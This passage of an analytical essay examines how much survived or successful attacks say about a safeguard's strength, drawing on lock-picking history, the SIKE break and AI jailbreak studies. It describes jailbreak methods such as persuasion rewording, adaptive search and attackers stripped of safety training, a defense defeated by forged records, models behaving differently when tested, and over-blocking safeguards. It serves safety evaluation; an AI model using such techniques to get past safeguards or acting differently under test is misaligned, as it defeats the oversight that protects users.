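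A million randomly chosen multiplications without an error would show that a calculator's errors are rare, which is enough for most uses, even though most possible multiplications remain untested. Such a test is weaker evidence of safety against attackers, because they don't choose their inputs at random. An accountant will probably never enter the one bad input among quadrillions, but an attacker needs only that one and may have a clever way to find it.

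By Bayes' rule, a break should change the confidence of someone who already trusts a safeguard far more than survival does. Their confidence before an attack must equal the average of their confidence after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a safeguard works, and the attack has a 50% chance of breaking it if it doesn't. They should expect the safeguard to survive with a probability of 97.5%, and survival would raise their confidence only to 97.4%. The 2.5% chance of a break balances that small, likely gain because a break would reduce their confidence to zero.

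Nobody can therefore consistently count both a survived attack and a successful one in favor of the same safeguard. A company might present a survived attack as proof that its filter works, and a successful attack as proof that its testing program works. The second claim could be true, but it is about the program, or perhaps the repaired filter, and the original filter still failed.

All this assumes that the reported break was real. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that two ways of scoring attacks on language models produced different success rates. It recommends that evaluators separate answers that merely don't refuse from answers that give useful help with causing harm. A rambling, useless answer might refute the claim that the model always refuses without refuting the claim that it never gives such help.

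### Herley's argument that some security claims are unfalsifiable

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) takes this asymmetry further, starting with predictions that have no deadline. The prediction that somebody will eventually guess a six-character password could come true tomorrow, but no number of years without a successful guess can show it to be false. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the prediction.

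Herley concluded that nobody can refute security advice of the form "a system needs this measure to be secure." A critic would have to point to a secure system that lacks the measure, but nobody can observe that a system is secure, because security concerns the future. One successful attack, however, refutes the claim that a measure is sufficient.

Newly discovered attacks can therefore add to the list of measures people supposedly must take, but no observation can remove one. Herley used password rules to illustrate the result. Someone with 100 accounts who follows the advice never to reuse a password, and who chooses reasonably strong random ones, must memorize 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi.

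Herley's argument also counts against some critics who dismiss survived attacks. A critic who answers each one with "somebody will break it eventually" is making a claim that no observation could refute, whereas an attacker could disprove a developer's claim that a filter is good enough.

One possible response to this problem is to define security as meeting a list of goals that testers can check. Defining robustness as the ability to withstand stated attackers for a stated effort is an example. Herley accepted that this approach makes security claims testable, but noted that a real attacker can do something the list left out, so harm can occur even when the system meets every goal.

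Mathematical proof has a similar limit. The Diffie-Hellman method, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a public channel, is provably secure if a certain calculation is too hard for any attacker. The proof does not establish that the calculation is too hard, and a successful attack could still show that this assumption was wrong.

A more modest defender might claim only that a measure improves security. If people who use the measure fare no better than people who don't, the defender can still say that the benefit hasn't had a chance to show, just as passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. When an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of users for several years to see any difference. Herley proposed stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible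 difference. A defender could claim, for example, that "this filter will withstand 40 hours of work by the team that broke the last version." The condition "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" does not qualify, because a defender can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

Bayesians can also reply that a claim no observation can refute can still become more or less probable. Fifteen quiet years make it less likely that attackers guess most such passwords within a year, though they don't rule out that attackers eventually will. Herley allowed for this, writing that probabilistic methods are very useful in practice when they assume realistic limits on what attackers know, can do and can afford. But those limits are partly a matter of judgment, and two analysts who judge them differently will get different probabilities of a break. No agreed scientific standard exists to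 settle such differences. Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* reviewed a decade of calls to make security research more scientific and found little clarity about what "scientific" would mean there.

### Why a better score need not mean a safer system

Developers often summarize many survived attacks as an attack success rate, and present a lower rate as progress. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing these rates often fails to show which system is safer. They consider a comparison meaningful if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would not show which drug works better, and they found that similar mismatches are common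 in tests of AI models.

Reported success rates often differ because the number of attempts differs. If a forbidden request gets through 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends it 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Two teams testing the same filter could therefore truthfully report success rates of 2% and 87%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that changing the number of responses allowed could even reverse the ranking of two attack methods. It recommends reporting how the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of interactions, which is also what someone facing a persistent attacker needs to know.

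Safeguards with identical test scores can still differ in important ways. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a defense for AI agents that approves actions based on events the platform has recorded. No attack succeeded while those records were intact, but when attackers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks got through. The zero is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness if outsiders can tamper with the records.

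*False Floors* reports no sign of a mechanical block, such as a permission error or a refused connection, in 520 defended episodes, but in 86 of them the agent or the judge referred to the policy. The policies may therefore have worked only because the agent read them and chose to comply, in which case an attacker who persuaded the agent not to comply would face no further barrier. The paper cautions that its data cannot establish how the policies worked.

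A safeguard's score can also improve because it blocks more legitimate requests. *The Same Zero* describes a defense in which a language model judges how trustworthy a piece of text is. In its permissive mode, 98.4% of attacks succeeded, and in its strict mode, it blocked every legitimate action. The two biology systems in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* did better, but they may have blocked up to 51.8% and 40.9% of comparable harmless requests, when the study's limit was 20%. An operator may well loosen or switch off a safeguard that obstructive, and the good score would then no longer apply to the system in use.

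Models can also behave differently in tests and in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real situations, so the tests were too pessimistic. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. These tests did not involve attackers, and the gap may run the other way for jailbreaks. OpenAI has begun to measure the gap directly, which is a better basis for applying test results to real use than assuming there is no gap.

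## How much depends on who attacked

The expert at the bank vault was hundreds of times more likely than the child to get through the same door if it was weak. A break chance therefore depends on both the attacker and the safeguard. Reports of survived attacks often leave out who attacked, or use a word like "hackers" that covers people with very different chances of success.

Imagine that 95% of the people who attack some kind of safeguard are novices, each with a 2% chance of defeating a weak one, and that the other 5% are experts with an 80% chance. For an attack by a person nobody can identify, the break chance is the weighted average:

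$$b = 0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.059$$

The likelihood ratio is then 1/(1 − 0.059), or 1.06, which raises the doubter's confidence from 5% to 5.3%. If the doubter learns that the attacker was an expert, the ratio becomes 5 and the same failure raises their confidence to 21%. Experts would have to make up about 62% of all attackers for a stranger's failure to double the odds.

The experts in this example carry out only 5% of the attacks but 68% of the successful ones. A long list of failed attacks can therefore come almost entirely from people who were never likely to succeed.

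### When strength decides the outcome

The mixture treats the outcome of each attack as a matter of chance. Some attacks are more like a contest of strength, in which the safeguard holds if it is stronger than the attack and fails otherwise. Suppose a safeguard's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, so the chance that it exceeds 8 is 20%. If the safeguard survives an attack of strength 3, its strength must be between 3 and 10, and the chance that it exceeds 8 rises to two in seven, or about 29%.

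| Strength of the survived attack | Break chance if the safeguard's strength is 8 or less | Likelihood ratio | Chance that its strength exceeds 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.625 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 7 | 0.875 | 8 | 67% |

Repeating an attack adds no evidence in this model, because a safeguard that withstands strength 3 once will withstand it every time. The chance that the safeguard works stays at 29% until someone tries a stronger attack. A crowd's failure can still be stronger evidence than one person's, because a crowd is more likely to include a strong attacker. If each attacker has a 5% chance of having strength 7 and otherwise has strength 1, one unknown attacker's failure raises the chance that the safeguard works from 20% to 23%. If a hundred such attackers fail, it rises to 66%, and adding more attackers from the same crowd can't raise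 it above 67%.

The earlier examples assumed that experts had the same chance of success in every hour, so each further hour of failed attack always added evidence. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposes measuring security by the effort that attackers spend before they succeed. In the simplest version, attackers are alike, work independently and succeed at random, so the formula from the earlier examples applies with total effort in place of hours. A hundred people who each work for an hour then count the same as one person who works for a hundred hours.

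Littlewood and colleagues called this approach naive and asked whether a system might instead fail only when an attack exceeds some threshold. They also thought the success rate could change as attackers put in more effort. Attackers try their most promising ideas first and don't repeat the ones that fail, which lowers the rate, but they also learn about the system, which raises it. The group didn't know which effect would be larger and called for experiments. A few well-documented cases can illustrate the models, but they can't show how often each one applies, because people remember such cases for ending in a dramatic break.

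### The Bramah lock

For decades, the lockmakers Bramah & Co. displayed a lock in their London shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make a tool to pick it. In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, who was in Britain representing an American lockmaker, picked it in 51 hours of work spread over 16 days.

The lock had a long record, but it had faced almost no attacks before Hobbs. Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, a history of Victorian lock-picking contests, lists one earlier challenger, an unidentified mechanic who failed after a week in 1817. Price, in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, an 1856 book by a safe-maker, reprints a statement that nobody had tried before Hobbs.

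The prize had not attracted capable people. Churchill's account suggests this was because most serious lock-pickers were rival locksmiths, who entered a contest when it would help their business. When another maker, Thomas Parsons, offered 1,000 guineas in 1837, somebody, presumably the lockmaker Charles Chubb, wrote on a copy of the poster that the locks weren't worth attacking because people would not buy them. A prize shows that the owner invited attacks, but an able attacker may have little reason to try.

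Chubb's own "detector" lock had a better record. A convict worked on one for several weeks in 1824, Thomas Hart spent about seven hours on another in 1832, and a third man tried in 1833, but all three failed. Most observers accepted that Hobbs picked one fairly within 30 minutes in 1851, although Chubb's firm disputed this for decades. If every picker had needed 30 minutes on average, with the same chance of success in each minute, the lock would have had less than one chance in a million of surviving Hart's seven hours. Hobbs must have had something the others lacked, which is consistent with the threshold model.

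Hobbs may not have been unusually dexterous. According to The Spectator in January 1852, he told an audience that he had practiced picking very little, that he studied the principle on which a lock worked, and that he knew many people who picked locks better than he did. He was selling a competing lock, so he had an interest in making British ones look easy to open. But if he was right, people who could have opened the Bramah lock had been around for some time, and its record showed only that they hadn't tried.

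Surviving an attack by Hobbs was much better evidence than surviving one by an anonymous mechanic, but how much better depended on how long he had. In 1854 he failed to pick a lock by Edwin Cotterill within the 24 hours allowed. The Bramah lock would presumably have passed the same test, since he had needed 51 hours to open it.

Defenders of the Bramah lock replied that no thief would ever work under Hobbs's conditions. He had sole access to the lock for 16 days and could leave an instrument in the keyhole throughout. Several commentators thought him too skilled to represent even professional burglars. This is a good argument if the claim is that the lock resists burglars, and Hobbs's success then refutes only the stronger claim that nobody could pick it. But burglars didn't have to pick the lock, and one journalist remarked that they found a jemmy, a short crowbar, as effective on the best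 locks as on the cheapest.

One weakness of the threshold model is that it puts every attack on one scale. A lock can be very strong against picking and weak against force, so surviving a great lock-picker is little evidence that it would survive a thief with a crowbar.

Bramah & Co. later put an improved lock in the window and invited Hobbs to try again. Hobbs, who had publicly declined all further challenges, did not. Churchill reports that the firm apparently had to withdraw an improved lock from display because so many passers-by idly asked to pick it. Many people were willing to try the new lock, but not the one person known to have opened its predecessor.

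### A cipher that survived ten years of review

A mechanical lock in a shop window may attract little serious attention, whereas cryptographers invite experts to attack a new cipher and publish the results. SIKE was a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, designed to be safe even from quantum computers. It was based on a mathematical problem that David Jao and Luca De Feo introduced in 2011. In July 2022, it was still under consideration in a contest that the US standards agency NIST had started in 2017 to choose such methods.

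In *The Case for SIKE* (2021), Costello, a member of the SIKE team, compared the problem behind SIKE with five famous problems on which other ciphers rely. Costello found that each of the five had lost some security in its first ten years, either in general or for the particular versions first proposed, while the problem behind SIKE had lost none. Costello argued that trust should be based on how long attackers have gone without progress, rather than how long a problem has existed.

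On July 30, 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Catholic University of Leuven announced that they had broken a post-quantum cryptography scheme without using a quantum computer. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) reports that their attack defeated the weakest version in 62 minutes and the strongest in just under a day. Another expert soon cut the first time to 10 minutes.

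Decru had been trying to build on the method. When that failed, he suspected that his approach might work as an attack instead. He and Castryck searched the literature and found a 1997 theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani that relates the curves used in SIKE to more complicated surfaces. Castryck said that once they saw that the theorem applied, the attack took them "one or two days".

A cryptographer who didn't know of the theorem may have had almost no chance of breaking SIKE, however many months they worked, while one who knew it and saw the connection was almost certain to succeed. Ten years of failures by people who didn't know of the theorem could therefore seem like strong evidence of security but be very weak evidence. The cryptographer Christopher Peikert, quoted in StatNano (2022), said that serious attacks usually come soon after a proposal, build up gradually, or only weaken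 the system. SIKE, by contrast, was totally broken after 11 to 12 years in which attackers had made essentially no progress.

Costello had noticed that SIKE had few potential attackers. He guessed that orders of magnitude more people could sketch the idea behind learning with errors, the problem on which several rival methods rely, than the idea behind SIKE's problem. He treated this mainly as an obstacle to adoption, since people are wary of what they don't understand. But it is also a reason to doubt SIKE's clean record, because when few people understand a problem, they will make little progress on it whether or not it is hard.

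The SIKE team also offered $5,000 and $50,000 for solving two small versions of the problem. Capable people may spend time on an attack because there is a prize, but they can still fail to think of the idea that would make it work.

Kristin Lauter had helped to develop the branch of cryptography behind SIKE and had also worked on the surfaces in Kani's theorem. She told Quanta Magazine that she was ashamed not to have thought of using them to attack SIKE. A lack of expertise among the people who examined SIKE therefore does not fully explain why the attack was missed. An attacker with all the necessary knowledge may still have only a modest chance of putting it together. In terms of the two models, the right expertise got an attacker over the threshold, but chance still affected whether that attacker succeeded.

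### Why new software has a quiet start

In both stories, a newcomer with a different approach broke the safeguard. The same attackers can also get better at breaking a safeguard as they become familiar with it, so surviving an attack soon after release is weaker evidence than surviving one later.

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues studied when security flaws were reported in 700 releases of 38 popular software products, including operating systems and web browsers. In 62% of releases, the wait for the first reported flaw was longer than the wait from the first to the second. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, and the median release went 110 days before anyone published a flaw that attackers could exploit. Ordinary bugs follow the opposite pattern, appearing fastest just after a release because users quickly run into the obvious ones.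 Clark and colleagues called the quiet start for security flaws the "honeymoon effect".

The researchers attribute the honeymoon, the time before a release's first reported flaw, to attackers needing time to learn a new system. Releases that reused old code had shorter honeymoons, which fits this explanation because attackers already knew that code. Access to the source code mattered less than one might expect. The median honeymoon was 115 days for open-source releases and 98 days for closed-source ones.

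The effect is real but moderate. If the first and second waits followed the same pattern, the first would be longer in about half of all releases, and the actual share in individual years ranged from 49% to 71%. Growing popularity could produce some of the effect, because attackers have little reason to study a release with few users in its first month. Either way, a quiet launch is weak evidence that a release is secure. Half of these releases went at least 110 days before anyone reported a flaw in them, so 110 quiet days correspond to a break chance of about 0.5 and a likelihood ratio of about 2.

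### Weak attacks in large numbers

Tests of AI models can hold the target fixed and change the attack. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had an AI model try to get 7,826 harmful requests past the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Franco added the newer Claude Fable 5.1 in a later round. A result counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

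The static attacks disguised each request in fixed ways. In the one-shot persuasion attacks, the attacker reworded the request once, without seeing how the target responded. In the adaptive search, the attacker tried several wordings, kept the promising ones and developed them further.

| Confirmed jailbreaks | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static attacks | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
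| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive search, answered prompts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Fable 5 withstood 46,939 of 46,956 static attacks. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because most of those attacks were variations on a few well-known tricks, much like a thousand attacks of strength 3. Adaptive search succeeded against the same model in 393 of 7,826 attempts.

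The two rates are not quite comparable, because each request went through six static disguises but only one adaptive search, and a single search involves many prompts. Counting by request narrows the gap, but even if every static success against Opus 4.8 involved a different request, the six disguises together would have worked on only 1% of requests, compared with 8.5% for the search.

More effort by the same attacker brought diminishing returns. The search had up to three rounds, and about half of its successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first. If the chance of success had been small and equal in every round, about a third would have come in the first. This resembles Littlewood and colleagues' description of an attacker who tries the best ideas first, and it suggests that running the same search for longer would add less evidence than using a different attacker.

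The last row of the table needs careful reading because Fable 5 returned no text to many prompts. Franco concludes that much of its advantage over Opus 4.8 under adaptive search came from declining to engage. On the prompts that each model answered, the two did almost equally badly. But declining is part of a safeguard's job, so 5% is the relevant figure for how often this attack works against Fable 5. The 9.7% figure is a useful warning about what could happen if Anthropic made the model more willing to answer.

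Franco's results are also evidence against a single scale of strength. On cybersecurity requests, the search and persuasion attacks together succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. Yet Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three models on crime and fraud, at 13.5%. We therefore learn little about one topic from an attacker's failure on another.

A break chance depends on the attacker, which makes the Fable 5.1 figures harder to interpret. Franco tested that model with a newer attacking model because the original was no longer the strongest available. The higher success rates could therefore reflect a weaker target, a stronger attacker or both. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have improved every method about equally, whereas persuasion succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, and search less than twice as often. This suggests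 that the target was weaker, but the newer attacker might have improved at persuasion in particular. Franco acknowledges that retesting Fable 5 with the new attacker would settle the question, and that nobody has done it.

All these rates are probably too low for the bare models, because the judges saw only answers that an automatic scorer had already flagged. They may be too high for commercial products, which can add filters and monitoring that Franco did not test.

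### The gap between attacker and target

Franco's first attacker was a fairly small model with 32 billion parameters, presumably much less capable than its targets. In a larger study that shows how much this gap could matter, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would agree to attack, and set them against 29 targets using four methods that imitate human red-teamers. Each attacker could make up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

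More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They turned each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and defined the gap δ as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. Their typical curve for the share of requests that an attacker unlocks is:

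$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.73\,\delta - 0.79)}}$$

The next table applies the curve to a target that scores 80% on the exam. It uses the success rate as the chance that a single request breaks the safeguard.

| Attacker's exam score | Requests unlocked | Likelihood ratio if one request stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 1.04 |
| 62% | 9% | 1.10 |
| 80% | 31% | 1.45 |
| 90% | 65% | 2.8 |

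The target is the same in every row, so the whole difference between the ratios of 1.04 and 2.8 comes from the attacker. The last two rows are for attackers stronger than any in the study, where the best scored about 62%. These rows rest on the assumption that a strong attacker does as well against a strong target as a weaker attacker does against a weaker target, if the gap between attacker and target is the same.

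An attacker's success also correlated more strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology than with its scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuasion draws on some of the same abilities as those subjects, though they stress that a correlation does not establish this. If they are right, a report that "experts" failed to jailbreak a model should specify what they were experts in. Excellent chemists, for example, could be able to judge whether an answer is dangerous but be poor at getting a model to give one.

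Four early Llama models from Meta withstood far stronger attackers than the curve predicts, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to the models' unusually heavy safety training. That fits the AI Security Institute's view that developers' effort matters most, but the institute also found that ability explains little of the variation in resistance, which is harder to reconcile with a curve based on ability. The results may differ because every attacker in Panfilov and colleagues' study was less capable than the leading commercial models it faced, while the institute used attacks from a public competition. If the contestants could outwit all the models, differences in the models' ability would have mattered less.

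### What failed human attacks say about AI attackers

Panfilov and colleagues used their curve to forecast how human red-teamers will fare, assuming a person would score 89.8% on the exam. The curve predicts that this person would unlock 64% of requests against a model that scores 80%, but only 11% against one that scores 95%. The person's failure on a request would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.8 for the first model and 1.1 for the second. Anyone who judged the person by past successes against the first model would overestimate how strongly a failure against the second supports the safeguard.

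The forecast may underestimate human attackers. An exam score is a crude measure of jailbreaking skill, and people reuse a trick that worked on one request when they try the next, which the four automated methods did not do. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the human participants as a group also outperformed the automated attack.

Even so, a safeguard's record against human attackers becomes a less reliable guide as AI attackers improve. In the threshold model, a safeguard that has survived an attack of strength 7 has a two in three chance of failing against the first attack of strength 9, no matter how many attacks of strength 7 it has survived. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever somebody releases a substantially stronger open model. The release gives everyone access to a stronger attacker, even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

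Littlewood and colleagues asked whether human attackers all choose from the same fairly small set of ideas. How much the record of failed human attacks carries over to AI depends on whether AI models draw on the same ideas. Years of human failure are a good reason to expect AI to fail too if the models mostly try what people would have tried, only faster, but those years count for much less if the models have ideas that people didn't. SIKE is a worrying precedent because the theorem that broke it had been in print for 25 years. The attackers needed no new equipment; they only had to know the theorem existed and see that it applied. A model trained on a large share of published mathematics is well placed to make connections of that kind.

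## Which attacks and defenses get reported

The examples so far assumed that readers would learn the result of an attack whether it succeeded or failed. In practice, readers usually hear about a survived attack because somebody, often the safeguard's owner, chose to tell them. However skilled the attacker was, an owner's announcement that an attack failed is weak evidence that the safeguard works if the owner of a worthless one would probably have announced the same thing.

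Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, discuss this problem using an old puzzle. Two of three prisoners, A, B and C, are going to die, and A's chance of dying is 2/3. A asks the jailer, who knows who will die, to name one of the other two who will. The jailer names B. Only A or C can now survive, but that alone doesn't lower A's chance of dying to 1/2, because at least one of B and C was certain to die and the jailer could have named someone whatever A's fate was. If the jailer chooses at random when both B and C are going to die, A's chance of dying is still 2/3. It falls to 1/2 only if the jailer always names B when B is going to die. What A should conclude from the answer therefore depends on how the jailer chooses whom to name.

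The owner of a safeguard that people often attack is in much the same position as the jailer, because they will nearly always have a failed attack to announce.

### How selection weakens the evidence

Suppose a safeguard faces n attacks, each with a break chance b if the safeguard is weak, and the owner publicizes one survival if there is any. A robust safeguard survives every attack, so its owner always has something to announce. The owner of a weak safeguard has nothing to announce only if all n attacks succeed, which has probability bⁿ if the attacks are independent. The likelihood ratio of the announcement is therefore:

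$$\frac{P(\text{announcement} \mid \text{robust})}{P(\text{announcement} \mid \text{weak})} = \frac{1}{1-b^n}$$

The table uses a break chance of 0.9 and the doubter who starts at 5%.

| Number of attacks | Chance that a weak safeguard yields an announcement | Likelihood ratio | Doubter's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 34.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 | 11.4% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 7.5% |
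| 20 | 88% | 1.14 | 5.7% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 1.005 | 5.0% |

The owner could truthfully issue the same press release in every row, and the attacker could be equally skilled in each.

The same formula applies to cherry-picking in statistics. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) considers a reporter who looks for a favorable result among N datasets when there is no real effect. If each dataset has a chance α of looking significant, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − α)^N. Requiring the reporter to present more datasets does not solve the problem. If a safeguard has faced 20 attacks and its owner announces three survivals whenever there are at least three, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. If the safeguard had faced only three attacks and survived them all, the ratio would have been 1,000.

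These figures depend on the attacks being independent. If all 20 attacks were identical and always had the same result, the owner would have nothing to choose from and the ratio would stay at 10. Selection weakens the evidence most when attackers vary a lot in skill, because the owner can then report the failure of an incompetent one. A detailed description of the attacker reduces this problem, which is a good reason to distrust announcements that don't include one.

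To correct for this effect, a reader needs to know how many attacks there were and how the owner decided which results to publish. If the owner chose one of the 20 attacks beforehand and promised to publish its result, that attack's failure has a ratio of 10, provided the reader hears nothing about the other 19. If the owner would have announced a result only after all 20 attacks failed, the announcement is much stronger evidence than surviving one attack. If a full record shows that one attack failed and 19 succeeded, the safeguard is certainly weak, assuming that these attacks never defeat a robust one.

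Readers who don't know how many attacks the owner faced have to average over the possibilities. Someone who thinks one attack and 20 are equally likely should expect an announcement about 49% of the time if the safeguard is weak. This gives a ratio of about 2, so even a moderate suspicion of hidden tests removes most of the evidence. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes ways to update when a listener doesn't know the speaker's rule. Under the rule in the table, a reader who can't set an upper limit on the number of attacks can't rely on a ratio above 1.

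### What to conclude from silence

Readers could protect themselves by treating every missing result as a bad one. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) used what he called a persuasion game to show when this works. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot lie. Buyers know this and assume whatever he withholds is unfavorable, so his best response is to disclose everything.

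For example, four companies might have the same expert attack their filters, which last 100, 50, 10 and 1 hours. Customers know that every company ran the test, and they assume each unpublished result is the average of all the unpublished results. If no company publishes, customers expect each filter to last about 40 hours, so the company with the 100-hour filter gains by publishing. Customers then expect about 20 hours from the other three, which gives the company with the 50-hour filter a reason to publish too. The company with the 10-hour filter publishes next for the same reason, and customers can work out that the remaining company has the worst filter. Economists call this unraveling.

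Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few results. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Readers of a press release with room for only three tests would be sensible to assume the same.

Milgrom's main result assumes that buyers can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." He noted that one could instead assume that buyers can't verify how much data the salesman has, but he left that case to others. That case is the usual one for safeguards, since outsiders seldom know what tests a company ran.

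In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would not reduce their firm's earnings. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), one answer is that some managers have no information, and a manager with bad news can pretend to be one of them.

Suppose the owner of a safeguard publishes a survival and hides a break, and let q be the probability that the owner ran one test. If the safeguard is robust, the owner is silent only when there was no test, which has probability 1 − q. If it is weak, the owner is also silent after a break, so the probability of silence is 1 − q + qb. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore (1 − q)/(1 − q + qb). The next table again uses a break chance, b, of 0.9.

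| Chance that the owner ran the test | Likelihood ratio of silence | Confidence after silence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 34% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 48% |

If customers are sure that a safeguard was tested, staying silent about the result hurts the company's reputation as much as publishing a break would. But the company can hide a break with almost no harm to its reputation if customers think a test was unlikely.

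Shin (1994), in *News Management and the Value of Firms*, modeled companies that don't lie but choose which news to release, and included how much the market believes their disclosures. A 2003 model by Shin is even closer to security testing because each piece of evidence is either good or bad, and the company can show any selection of it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* identifies a common theme in this research: full disclosure breaks down when the audience doesn't know how much evidence there is and the company can't prove that it has no more.

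The same paper gives the example of an investment record. If investors don't know how long somebody has been trading, that person can leave out low returns by pretending to have a shorter record. A developer can similarly start counting survived attacks after the last break. That is fair if the developer has replaced the filter, because the old breaks were in a different safeguard. But the old breaks are still relevant to the base rate for that developer's filters.

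Companies also have innocent reasons to stay silent, such as the risk that details of a test will help attackers. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that such a risk can prevent full disclosure only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosing. Publishing the number of attacks and successes usually isn't dangerous, even when publishing the techniques is, so that danger is a poor excuse for withholding the numbers.

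Whether real audiences are suspicious enough is a separate question. George Mason University's *‘Nothing to see here’* (2025) describes research by Min Shen and three other accounting scholars on 35,330 firm-years of company and outside disclosures from 2003 to 2016. The results suggest that traders recognize when companies release good news pre-emptively as a distraction, and change how they look for information. But traders have money at stake and can turn to analysts and credit rating agencies. Most people who read that a chatbot's filter withstood an attack have neither that incentive nor such outside sources.

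### What developers, attackers and journalists choose to report

Developers like to publicize refusals. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The refusal is a survived attack, but OpenAI picked it for a report of case studies, so it does not show how often ChatGPT refuses such requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI seldom stick to one platform and sometimes use several models. ChatGPT's refusal may therefore have done little to stop the campaign.

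Developers sometimes disclose that an attack broke their safeguard, particularly when they expect the news to come out anyway. Such a disclosure is more credible than an announcement that the safeguard survived, since a company would rarely gain by inventing a break.

Researchers who attack safeguards have the opposite incentive. Someone who breaks a well-known filter can write a paper about it, but someone who fails will often move on to another target. This is a version of the file-drawer problem, in which scientists publish studies that found an effect and leave the others unpublished. *Time to adjust* (2020) notes that readers cannot know the missing studies took place. According to *Sampling models for selective inference* (2025), if everyone publishes only the successes, the literature will overstate the effect and can lead people to believe in one that does not exist.

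Papers on new defenses tend to make safeguards look strong, while papers on new attacks tend to make them look weak. Averaging the two would not correct for this, because nobody knows how many results of either kind go unreported. Criminals also distort the record. They have a strong incentive to hide successful attacks, since publicity would prompt the developer to fix the flaw.

Bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, can make the distortion worse if their terms require secrecy. Suppose participants have a 90% chance of breaking a weak safeguard, but the terms keep four in five breaks from being published. A weak safeguard then has an 82% chance of producing no public break, so the lack of one has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The company running the program knows about every break, so a lack of breaks in its own records has the full ratio of 10. Secrecy can be justified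 while the company repairs a flaw, but permanent secrecy prevents outsiders from learning much from the program.

The press also selects what to report. Goldman, Martel and Schneemeier (2021) built a model in which companies make announcements, journalists choose which ones to cover, and traders see only the coverage. The journalists favor negative news that companies have manipulated less. The model is about financial news and does not measure what newspapers print. If technology reporting works in a similar way, people will hear mostly about successful attacks from newspapers and mostly about failed ones from company blogs.

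### OpenAI's banned accounts and 0DIN's catalog

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes Russian and Iranian influence campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. It is a useful account of how such campaigns work, but OpenAI could describe only the ones it had caught, which may not be typical.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write updates for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut "helped get them caught." Operatives who wrote their own memos would have given OpenAI less to find. For example, if half of all campaigns were careless, and OpenAI caught 80% of those but only 10% of the careful ones, careless campaigns would make up about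 89% of those in its reports.

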